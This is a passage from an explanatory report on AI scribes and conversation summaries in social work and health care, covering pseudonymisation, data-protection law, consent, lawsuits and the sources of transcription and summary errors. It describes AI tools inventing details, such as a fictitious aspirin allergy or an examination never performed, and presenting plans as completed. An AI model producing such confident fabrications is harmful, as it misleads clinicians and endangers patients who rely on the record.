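The model can also drop or swap codes in the summary. It may write "her former partner" instead of PERSON_3, which is fine if Mina has only one. If it writes PERSON_2 instead of PERSON_3, the software will put Sam's name into a sentence about Daniel, and the sentence will still read naturally. A simple check can catch a code that isn't in the key, but not a real code in the wrong place. The code PERSON_2 also leaves out the fact that Sam is a small boy, so a label such as CHILD_1 may produce a better summary, though it reveals a little more.

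The rest of the conversation is unchanged, so the supplier would still receive the line about the only night vet in town and the fire at the surgery, along with any names the software missed.

Restoring details worked well in the customer-service test by Albanese and colleagues, which is the closest evidence. But customer-service calls seldom involve a whole family, so mix-ups are probably more common in social work.

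### Keeping the conversation in-house or under contract

An organisation can avoid codes by running the speech recognition and the language model on its own machines. No outside company receives the conversation, so the names can stay in. The organisation needs suitable computers and people to look after them, and it can use only downloadable models. Models that fit on modest hardware may also be weaker, like the small one in the Oxford study whose output included invented medical history. The organisation also becomes solely responsible for security, and a council isn't necessarily better at that than a large supplier.

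The alternative is a contract under which the supplier receives the whole conversation, names included, and promises to delete it after a set time and not to train its models on it. A buyer needs both promises, because a supplier could keep recordings for a month without training on them, or train on transcripts before deleting them. Training matters because a model can sometimes reproduce its training data. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) cites earlier attacks that extracted word-for-word passages, including personal details, from language models. If the contract bans training only on "identifiable" data, the supplier may still be free to train on transcripts with the names removed, even though removing names often doesn't make a transcript anonymous.

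A contract can't stop a break-in, and a customer can rarely tell whether the supplier follows it. It probably still protects care records better than coding does, because it covers the whole conversation, and much of what identifies Mina is in her story. Coding is worth adding where it doesn't damage the summaries.

### When coded data still count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to pseudonymised data held by anyone who has the key. Mina's coded transcript would therefore be personal data for a council in the EU, however good the codes were. It is less clear whether the transcript would be personal data for a company that received it without the key.

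The EU's highest court ruled on a case like this in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share data with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

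In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that coded data aren't always personal data for everyone (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, press release, 2025). If the codes prevented Deloitte from identifying the commenters, the comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected them and could identify the commenters. The Court also held that an opinion is by its nature closely linked to the person who expresses it. It sent the case back to a lower court.

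The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. A council in the EU therefore couldn't avoid telling Mina about its supplier by coding her transcript first. The supplier could claim to hold no personal data only if it had no reasonable way to identify her, which would be hard to argue once it had read about the fire. If the supplier did the coding itself, its claim would be even weaker, because it would have had the names.

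EU law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, partly to take account of the ruling. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that national governments dropped it in a draft the following February. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that the governments' September compromise left the general definition alone but would have added that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for an organisation that can't identify the individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October the governments agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.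 Until a new law passes, the GDPR and the Court's reading of it apply.

Britain kept the GDPR's definition of personal data after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed other parts of data protection law but not this definition. The 2025 ruling doesn't bind British courts, but they may consider it. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, already takes a similar view. It says the same data can be personal for the organisation with the key and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Its guidance suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a competent person without prior knowledge who searches the internet and asks around. Daniel has prior knowledge, so an organisation has to consider people like him separately.

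American health care has more specific rules. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, an organisation can de-identify data in two ways:

- **Safe Harbor** requires it to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include names, phone numbers, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. The organisation must also not know that what remains could identify the person.
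- **Expert Determination** requires someone with suitable statistical training to find that the risk of identification is very small and to document the analysis. The organisation may then be able to keep some dates or places.

Safe Harbor is easier to check, but occupations aren't on its list. Under official guidance, an organisation couldn't rely on it if the record described the patient as a former president of the state university, because the organisation would know that this identifies the patient. "The only night vet in town" raises the same problem. Expert Determination suits conversations better, provided that the expert considers what a language model with web search can find. HIPAA also lets the organisation use codes that it can reverse later, as long as it doesn't derive them from facts about the patient, such as initials or a date of birth, or disclose how to reverse them.

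Neither route helps with a summary that has to name the patient. A hospital can instead send conversations that name the patient to a supplier under a "business associate agreement", a contract that requires the supplier to protect those conversations. HIPAA Journal explains that HIPAA then doesn't require the patient's consent. State recording laws may still require it.

### What people are told and what they can refuse

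California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) offers clinics in the state a short script. The clinician explains that a "secure AI tool" will record the conversation and draft a note, that the clinician will review the note, and that refusing won't affect the patient's care. The script omits the supplier's name and how long the supplier keeps the audio. These omissions may raise consent rates, since fuller explanations were associated with lower rates in the review by O'Kane and colleagues.

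NHS England generally requires staff only to tell patients about the tool, but most people would prefer to be asked. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, in which 81% wanted professionals to tell them and get their consent. Another 11% wanted to be able to opt out but not to give consent every time. Of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of an AI scribe, although in many cases there may not have been one. One patient told Healthwatch, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did" with the doctor. Americans are also unsure whether AI is involved in their care and want to be told, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026).

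In the Healthwatch poll, 48% would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 28% when talking about mental health and 23% when talking about domestic abuse. Healthwatch recommends that professionals switch the tool off for sensitive topics when a patient asks. Ruth could switch it off when Mina starts to talk about Daniel, but she would then have to write the most important part of the record herself. Mina would also have to feel able to ask, and Healthwatch warns that some patients may not raise a sensitive subject at all.

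Other people's interests are harder to protect. Sam is six and can't give meaningful consent. Leila isn't there, so nobody asks her before the phone records that she takes antidepressants. The law firm Alston & Bird advises health organisations to check that spouses and carers in the room know about the recording, but this doesn't help people the speakers only mention.

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested how the method of recording affects people's sense of fairness in social care. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102. The carers read about Alex, who becomes tearful during a social worker's assessment of care needs at home. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random, in which the social worker typed notes, used an AI summary after checking it, or used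 one without checking it. The carers then rated the process. The scores below are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
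| provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |

Checking the summary raised the scores for transparency and information to about the level of typed notes, but privacy still scored much lower, which makes sense because checking a draft doesn't undo the recording. Yet the privacy score also fell when nobody checked the summary, even though checking doesn't change who has the audio. Some of the carers' answers about privacy may therefore reflect a more general distrust.

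In the stories, the social worker doesn't tell Alex about the recording or ask for permission, and nothing explains where the audio goes. The experiment therefore can't show how much consent would have improved the scores. Consent came up often in the carers' written comments, along with doubts about whether vulnerable people can give it. Some carers also wanted the person to receive the summary and be able to correct it. The sample wasn't representative of the public, and people may react differently when the conversation is their own.

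### Lawsuits over recordings

Jose Saucedo learned that an AI scribe had recorded his July 2025 appointment at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego only when he read the notes, according to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a guide to his case by the software supplier Glacis. Sharp allegedly told him that the audio would stay on the scribe supplier's servers for about 30 days and that Sharp couldn't remove it sooner. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that his proposed class action accuses Sharp of secretly recording patients with a tool from Abridge and falsely documenting their consent. Holland & Knight (2026) list a second Californian case, Stewart v. Kurien, which also alleges false consent statements.

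If these allegations are true, the notes contain false evidence that patients agreed to the recording. The professional should enter the statement of consent after asking the patient, and a tool shouldn't generate it from a template.

The plaintiffs in the Sharp case also argue that sending audio outside the organisation breaks California's wiretapping law even if nobody at the supplier listens to it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). Processing the audio on the hospital's own machines would answer that argument, but not the complaint about missing consent. Washington, Gueretta and Matulic's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) makes similar claims on behalf of three patients against Sutter Health and a second Californian provider. A class action under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law followed, according to O'Brien's *Wiretapping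 class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026). Alston & Bird compare such cases to earlier suits over tracking software on hospital websites, in which plaintiffs used damages fixed by statute to press for settlements. A settlement would therefore be weak evidence that a recording harmed anyone.

Some disputes are mainly about what suppliers do with the recordings. In November 2026, Van Alstin reported a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio (*Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). A parent alleges that nobody told the family about the recording and that the supplier, Abridge, used patients' conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

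A contract that bars a supplier from keeping or reusing conversations may help to protect the customer in court as well as the people recorded. In one lawsuit, users of Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes work meetings, accuse the company of recording people without everyone's consent and training its models on the conversations. Otter replied that it only provides a service to whoever runs the meeting, so it can't be an eavesdropper. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used the conversations for its own purposes, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. The judge dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and some plaintiffs' privacy claims, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai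 Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The court hasn't decided whether Otter did what the plaintiffs allege.

A judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no right to an AI scribe's audio recording because it was similar to handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA, which represents doctors, calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. In Britain, Mina could ask for a copy while the recording exists.

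### Summaries of many conversations at once

Organisations may also want to learn from their conversations as a whole. Ruth's council could group thousands of visits by topic and publish a short summary of each group, without releasing any transcript. These summaries don't need to name anyone, but personal details can still get into them.

Mehta's CanaryBench experiment used 3,000 artificial conversations to measure how often summaries reveal personal details. Mehta planted unique details, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of the conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 topic groups and summarised each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups with planted details, 50 had a summary that revealed at least one (96.2%). Only 51 of the 1,835 planted details leaked (2.8%), since a summary that quotes a few conversations can expose only a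 few people.

The software wasn't a language model and copied its examples word for word, so leaks were almost inevitable. A language model told to paraphrase would probably repeat fewer email addresses, but it might still mention a night vet whose surgery burned down. This test would have missed that because it counted only exact copies of the planted details.

Mehta then published summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that matched a list of patterns. The leaks fell to zero, while the number of published summaries fell from 54 to 32. But the patterns covered the planted details, so the software was already set up to find them. Mehta also didn't test the two safeguards separately. The minimum counts conversations rather than people, so a family that Ruth visited 25 times could make up a whole group by itself.

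For especially sensitive subjects, Mehta suggests publishing statistics instead of written summaries. Statistics don't include details such as email addresses, but small numbers can still identify people. If a council reports one new case of domestic violence in a village this month, the neighbours may know who is involved.

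## Where do false statements and gaps in a summary come from?

Ruth's draft included a support group that nobody had mentioned and left out Daniel's visit on Sunday. Errors like these can arise when software transcribes the audio, when it labels the speakers, or when the language model writes the summary. Each step uses the output of the one before. A language model can sometimes correct a wrongly transcribed word using the rest of the conversation, but it can also write a convincing sentence based on the mistake.

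### Misheard words

Speech recognition software chooses words that fit the sound and are likely to come next. Drug names are hard to recognise because many sound alike and most are rare in ordinary speech. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 simulated consultations. One note recorded Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, as cetirizine, an allergy tablet. In *MedAstra* (2026), ordinary speech recognition got only 71.6% of the medical terms right in a set of spoken medical questions.

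An overall accuracy figure does not show whether drugs or names were misheard. A transcript with 95% of its words right can still contain the wrong drug (Behling, 2026, *MedWER*).

Speech recognition also omits some words by design. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. Most of the services automatically removed fillers such as "um", and OpenAI's sometimes removed repeated words. This makes transcripts easier to read, but they lose spoken hesitations as well as pauses.

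### Text invented during silence

Speech recognition can also produce text when nobody is speaking. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper model. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice and checked by hand the passages that differed.

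Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or relative, or a line that seemed to come from a broadcaster. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and recordings with longer pauses were more likely to produce it. These rates are probably too low, because the method missed invented text that was the same both times.

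When the researchers reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it produced invented text for only 12 of them. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, which gave the other products an advantage.

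Newer systems from other developers also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings that should have produced none, and that FunASR did so for 29.3%.

Whisper remains widely used, and its large-v3 version still has the fault. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that it wrote words for 26 of 42 recordings of near-silence and for 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of other sounds without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the figure was 40.3%, so the rate depends on the sounds. These percentages don't apply directly to a home visit, which is mostly speech, but a visit also includes pauses and perhaps the sound of a television or kettle.

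Zolkepli attributes the fault to how Whisper works. Whisper writes text using a language model guided by the audio. When there is little sound, the model produces phrases that were common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". It has no way to write silence, so it has to end the transcript instead. Developers who train newer models on Whisper's transcripts usually cut the recordings down to the parts with speech, so the training data contains hardly any examples where the correct transcript is empty.

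The 1.4% rate in the 2023 test comes from recordings that lasted only about ten seconds each. A half-hour visit contains 180 stretches of that length, so the same rate would produce two or three inventions per visit. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. One of these, from a woman describing her mother's death, included the invented German sentence "My wife, whom I loved so much." A summary of that transcript could easily record that the speaker had lost her wife.

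### When a question becomes an answer

Suppose Ruth asks Mina, "He's never hit Sam?", and Mina looks away. If the transcription software attributes that line to Mina and omits the question mark, the transcript contains a clear denial from a mother who said nothing. A summary that matches the transcript would then misrepresent the conversation.

When a transcript lacks speaker names, one person's words can seem to be another's. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, removed the speakers' names from transcripts of political debates to imitate the output of their company's speech recognition. In one French presidential debate, the presenter asked Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, but his rival François Hollande spoke next, promising to raise a school allowance by 25%. Without the names, the promise reads as Sarkozy's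 answer.

The researchers then had small language models summarise debates with this kind of damage. Of the two models they examined most closely, one named every speaker in 48.3% of the debates and the other in 17.2%. Larger models would probably do better, but the company has to keep its data in-house, and a council might have to as well.

The better model sometimes attributed quotations to speakers from its training data when it was tested on five of the company's own debates. A model trained on old case files might likewise put someone from another family into Mina's summary.

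### Errors the language model introduces

One of the three tools that Fox and colleagues tested received written transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition can't have caused its mistakes. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. The tool's note read "Thumb spica applied". The model had taken the retracted suggestion from the transcript and recorded it as the final decision.

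The other two tools worked from audio, and some of their errors may have started earlier. One tool recorded a plan as already done. The patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with reception, but the note listed it as performed in the clinic that day. Anyone relying on the note would have no reason to book the test. Similarly, if a summary changed Ruth's promise to ring the school to "school contacted", perhaps nobody would ring.

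A **negation** is often a single short word, so it is easy to lose. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination". The AI scribe dropped the "null", leaving "demyelination", which is nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Tools can also add a negation. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had denied both.

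Models also fill **blanks** with invented details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so this error could lead them to withhold a treatment the patient needs. Another note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the patient's name was inaudible. Both tools worked from audio, so they may have transcribed a faint sound wrongly. The tool that worked from transcripts could not have made that mistake, but several of its notes called a patient female when nobody had stated the patient's sex. None of the tools had access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and sexes.

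A **template** can lead the model to fill in a section that should have been left out. Two of the tools recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note still had an examination section describing a rash. Whatever the patient had said about the rash now looked like something the clinician had seen. If Ruth's template had a heading for the condition of the home, the model could do the same with Mina's remarks about the flat, and a reader would assume that Ruth had checked.

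### Why models fill gaps and readers miss it

A language model learns which words usually follow others. In the records it learned from, findings nearly always follow the heading "Examination", and "man" or "woman" nearly always follows an age. Few records contain "the patient's answer was inaudible". An invented finding can therefore be a more probable continuation than a blank, just as "thank you for watching" can be a more probable output from Whisper than no text. Training may make this worse if the people rating a model's answers prefer notes that look complete.

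Some invented details look as if they came from a sample form. Fortune (2025) reported an NHS case in which a tool gave a patient false diagnoses and invented a "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road". The tool was processing a medical document rather than a conversation, but a model summarising a conversation can fill an empty field in the same way.

Most inventions are much harder to spot in a summary. Errors in a raw transcript are often obvious because the words don't make sense. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which should be "orchestra violins". *Calm-Whisper* (2025) suggests that reviewers can usually recognise text that speech recognition has invented in the middle of real speech. Even if they can, the language model then rewrites everything in the same smooth professional style, which removes the odd phrases that would have warned a reader.

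Precise details make a false statement look even more reliable. One patient in the three-scribe audit said the pain had started "yesterday", but the note gave the start as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The date came from the day the researchers ran the test. The patient never mentioned a time of day, but a reader would assume that somebody had asked.

### What the summary leaves out

Every summary leaves things out. Half an hour of talk is roughly 4,500 words. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the notes averaged about 400 words. At that length, a summary of a half-hour conversation leaves out more than nine words in ten, and a tighter limit forces the model to omit more.

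The template affects what a summary leaves out. In one consultation, a clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would see a plan without a reason for it. Fox and colleagues found this type of omission in 22 consultations, all summarised by the tool that worked from written transcripts, and it occurred with both of that tool's templates. They attribute it to the product's note format. If they are right, the supplier could fix it by changing the format, without a better model.

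The rest depends on what the model treats as important, which it has learned largely from other people's records. It can easily treat a detail that seldom appears in medical notes as small talk. One tool left out a clinician's instruction to stay off work until the problem was sorted out. Lucas Seuren, who co-wrote a 2026 review of AI scribes, warns in an article from the University of Edinburgh (2026) that patients' stories may be lost, which could further disadvantage people whom services already marginalise. In Mina's case, a model might drop the remark that Leila can't babysit any more, even though it means Mina has just lost the person who helped her most.

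Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing in the summary shows that something is missing. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and had no entry for allergies. A later reader can't tell whether the clinician forgot to ask, the patient had no allergies, or the tool left out the answer. Only someone who remembers the conversation or checks the transcript would notice the omission.

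### The Healthwatch England cases

The demyelination error is one of four cases from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. Stanciuc described them on 31 August 2026, citing a Guardian report from that day. In the second case, an AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. In the third, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In the fourth, it recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

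Healthwatch had already published an article about the research behind the warning on 16 July, with a link to its full findings. The article includes the line that newspapers later quoted, that inaccuracies "may persist" in records if patients don't catch them. It doesn't give details of the four cases, but it quotes a patient who is also a health professional and who spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff told the patient it was "a typo". That may be the demyelination case, but the article doesn't name the diagnosis.

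Healthwatch collected 44 stories through a survey that anyone could choose to answer, so the cases show that these errors happen but not how often. It also says that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

The cases are also hard to trace to a cause. The similar drug name suggests a mishearing, and the missing migraine instruction is an omission. But either speech recognition or the language model could have dropped "null". The model may have invented the Prozac instruction, or, if the tool had access to earlier records, it might have taken the drug from an old entry and presented it as part of the new consultation. Comparing the audio, the transcript and the summary would settle most of these questions, but an organisation can't do this if it deletes the audio and transcript after sign-off.

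An Australian urologist also couldn't establish exactly how an error got into one of her letters, though she thought it came from dictation or transcription. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the letter said a patient, Rebecca Green, was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which Green says she has never done. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that the error would affect her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter.

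### Reducing errors at the source

Better audio makes speech recognition more reliable. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for clips in which Whisper wrote words when there was no speech or kept repeating itself. This happened in 54.7% of clips from noisy YouTube recordings, 2.94% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. These collections also differ in ways other than sound quality. Podcasts had a rate of only 0.41%, which Zolkepli attributes to their clips containing little except speech. Ruth could put her phone closer to the family, and the tool could use a speech detector to remove silent stretches before transcription, provided the detector is good enough to keep Sam's "mm-hm".

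Developers can also change the speech recognition model. *Calm-Whisper* describes a modification that cut invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80% and kept the model's accuracy on real speech. But Zolkepli found that training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss speech. One version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, produced words for only 16.7% of the near-silent recordings, but it also recovered only 41.1% of a set of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

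Zolkepli added training recordings in which a computer voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learns to write them only when they are spoken. The best model trained this way wrote words for one of the 42 near-silent recordings and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

For drug names, software can check doubtful words against medical terms that sound similar. With the method in *MedAstra*, the share of correct medical terms rose from 71.6% to 89.6%. *MedSpeak* (2026) reports that the word error rate fell from 7.72% to 2.99%, although a language model trained without the extra medical knowledge reached 3.58%. Both papers used spoken medical questions, which are much tidier than a consultation in which people interrupt each other.

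Sometimes the information that a record needs is never spoken. Menz and colleagues filmed 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines with camera glasses and gave the recordings to a tool built on Google's Gemini model. The tool got 98% of the details right from the video and 81% from the sound alone. Most of the difference came from the strength and form of each medicine, which the tool got right 97% of the time from video but 28% from sound, since people seldom read the whole packet aloud. The researchers had tuned their instructions for video, so the tool could probably do somewhat better with sound. A camera might have caught the broken lock on Mina's door, but filming a family at home is more intrusive than recording their voices.

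The same experiment offers the nearest thing to evidence for **prompts that allow "not stated"**. The tool filled in fixed fields and could mark any of them as missing. Working from audio alone, it made 410 errors, of which 358 were details marked as missing rather than wrong answers. This is encouraging because a pharmacist can see a blank and look up the detail. But Menz and colleagues didn't test a prompt without this option, so the experiment can't show how many invented details it prevented. A model can also use the option wrongly. Even with video, the tool marked ten details as missing that were in the recording. It also recorded that a patient allergic to prawns had no known allergies.

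Ruth's template could also distinguish "not asked" from "asked, but no clear answer". For the question about Sam's safety, the second label would be more accurate than the draft's statement that he said he feels safe.

A tool can also **link each sentence to the transcript**. If the software rejected every sentence without a supporting passage, the invented support group would probably disappear from Ruth's draft. There is little direct evidence that links prevent errors. Menz and colleagues' tool supplied a transcript and still images with each report, and these were enough to recover all ten details that the tool had wrongly marked as missing. However, the researchers already knew which details to look for, unlike a pharmacist checking a new report.

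A link can even give false reassurance. The link from "Thumb spica applied" would lead to a passage where the clinician does mention a thumb spica, and a hurried reader might stop before the correction. A link to the transcript also doesn't expose a misheard drug name unless the reader can play the audio. Links wouldn't help Ruth notice that Daniel's visit on Sunday is missing either, because the summary has no sentence about it to click on.

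## How often are summaries wrong, and why do published rates disagree?

Published hallucination rates for summaries of medical texts run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries. Some of that range reflects real differences between tools and tasks. But researchers also count different things and use different rules to decide what is an error. In one experiment, reviewing the same notes under a different rule raised the share with an error from 28% to 97%.

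Nearly all the evidence concerns AI scribes. One of the few figures from elsewhere comes from the Home Office, which rejected 9% of the asylum interview summaries in its pilot. That figure counts whole summaries rather than individual errors.

### The main studies

The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors checked notes sentence by sentence. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated the notes from their own clinics. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared one company's AI notes with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings.

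In 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, as UW Medicine reported. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI scribes in Canada. The table also includes the audit of three scribes by Fox and colleagues, cited earlier for its examples of errors.

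| Study | Conversations | Who judged the notes | Main result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Acted consultations, 450 notes | Two doctors per note, then a senior clinician | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences; omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences | Tortus AI, a scribe supplier that employed all the researchers |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits, 356 notes | The physicians who saw the patients | Omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% | University of California, Davis, as a quality project |
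| Palm and colleagues | 97 real visits | Two clinicians per note, who didn't know who wrote it | Hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes | Suki AI, the scribe's supplier |
| Reddy and colleagues | Five acted visits | 30 raters, who didn't know who wrote the notes | Lower quality scores for AI than for human notes in all five visits | Veterans Health Administration |
| Ha and colleagues | Four acted visits | Four researchers, with advice from family doctors | "Good" to "excellent" notes from all six products, but none consistently free of errors | A Toronto hospital, using products from a project that Ontario's health ministry funded |
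| Fox and colleagues | 142 acted or scripted consultations, 565 notes | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | At least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes | Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI |

No study in the table combines real conversations, reviewers who could check the recording, and researchers independent of the supplier. The hospital physicians in California worked from memory, while the reviewers who had recordings of real visits were part of a study by the company that made the scribe.

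### A rate per sentence and a rate per note

Ruth's draft has five sentences, and the one about the support group is invented. Her tool's hallucination rate is therefore 20% if measured per sentence and 100% if measured per note.

The same arithmetic applies to Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences. The notes averaged 29 sentences. Suppose a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, whatever happens in the others. The chance that all 30 are clean is

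0.9853^30 ≈ 0.64

so about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. A supplier that advertises a 1.47% rate and a hospital that finds hallucinations in a third of its notes could be describing the same tool.

In reality, hallucinations cluster, which lowers the share of notes affected. The researchers tried 18 set-ups on 25 notes each. One set-up, in which the model turned the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 hallucinations. The other 137 were spread over 425 notes, so at most 162 of the 450 notes (25 plus 137) can have had one. That is also 36%, so the figure is an upper limit here rather than a best estimate.

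The 1.47% also pools good and bad set-ups, and seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so it isn't the error rate of any product. All the AI notes came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well do better. Prompts made a large difference too. One prompt instructed the model to record every important negative finding and to mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four with an earlier prompt to one with this prompt, and major omissions fell from 24 to ten. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

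The 3.45% omission rate has a different denominator, the number of sentences in the transcript. Transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, so the rate works out at 3.8 omissions per note. If omissions were independent, about 98% of notes would lack at least one detail that the reviewers thought relevant. But only 17% of omissions were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations.

Other researchers often lose these distinctions when they quote the figures. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* gives both rates as shares of nearly 13,000 sentences. That is the number of sentences in the notes, but the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The paper also quotes a commentary's statement that modern scribes have "overall error rates of approximately 1–3%", without a unit. Someone who took this to mean 1% to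 3% of notes would expect a far safer tool than any study in the table found.

Some studies use even smaller units than a sentence. For the camera tool that Menz and colleagues tested, the 2% error rate is per detail, such as a patient's date of birth or the strength of one medicine. If errors were independent, a medicines list with 20 such details would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake.

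### What physicians found in their own notes

Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of them. In 9.3% of the rated notes they found an "accidental inclusion", Taylor and colleagues' term for something from the conversation that the tool recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

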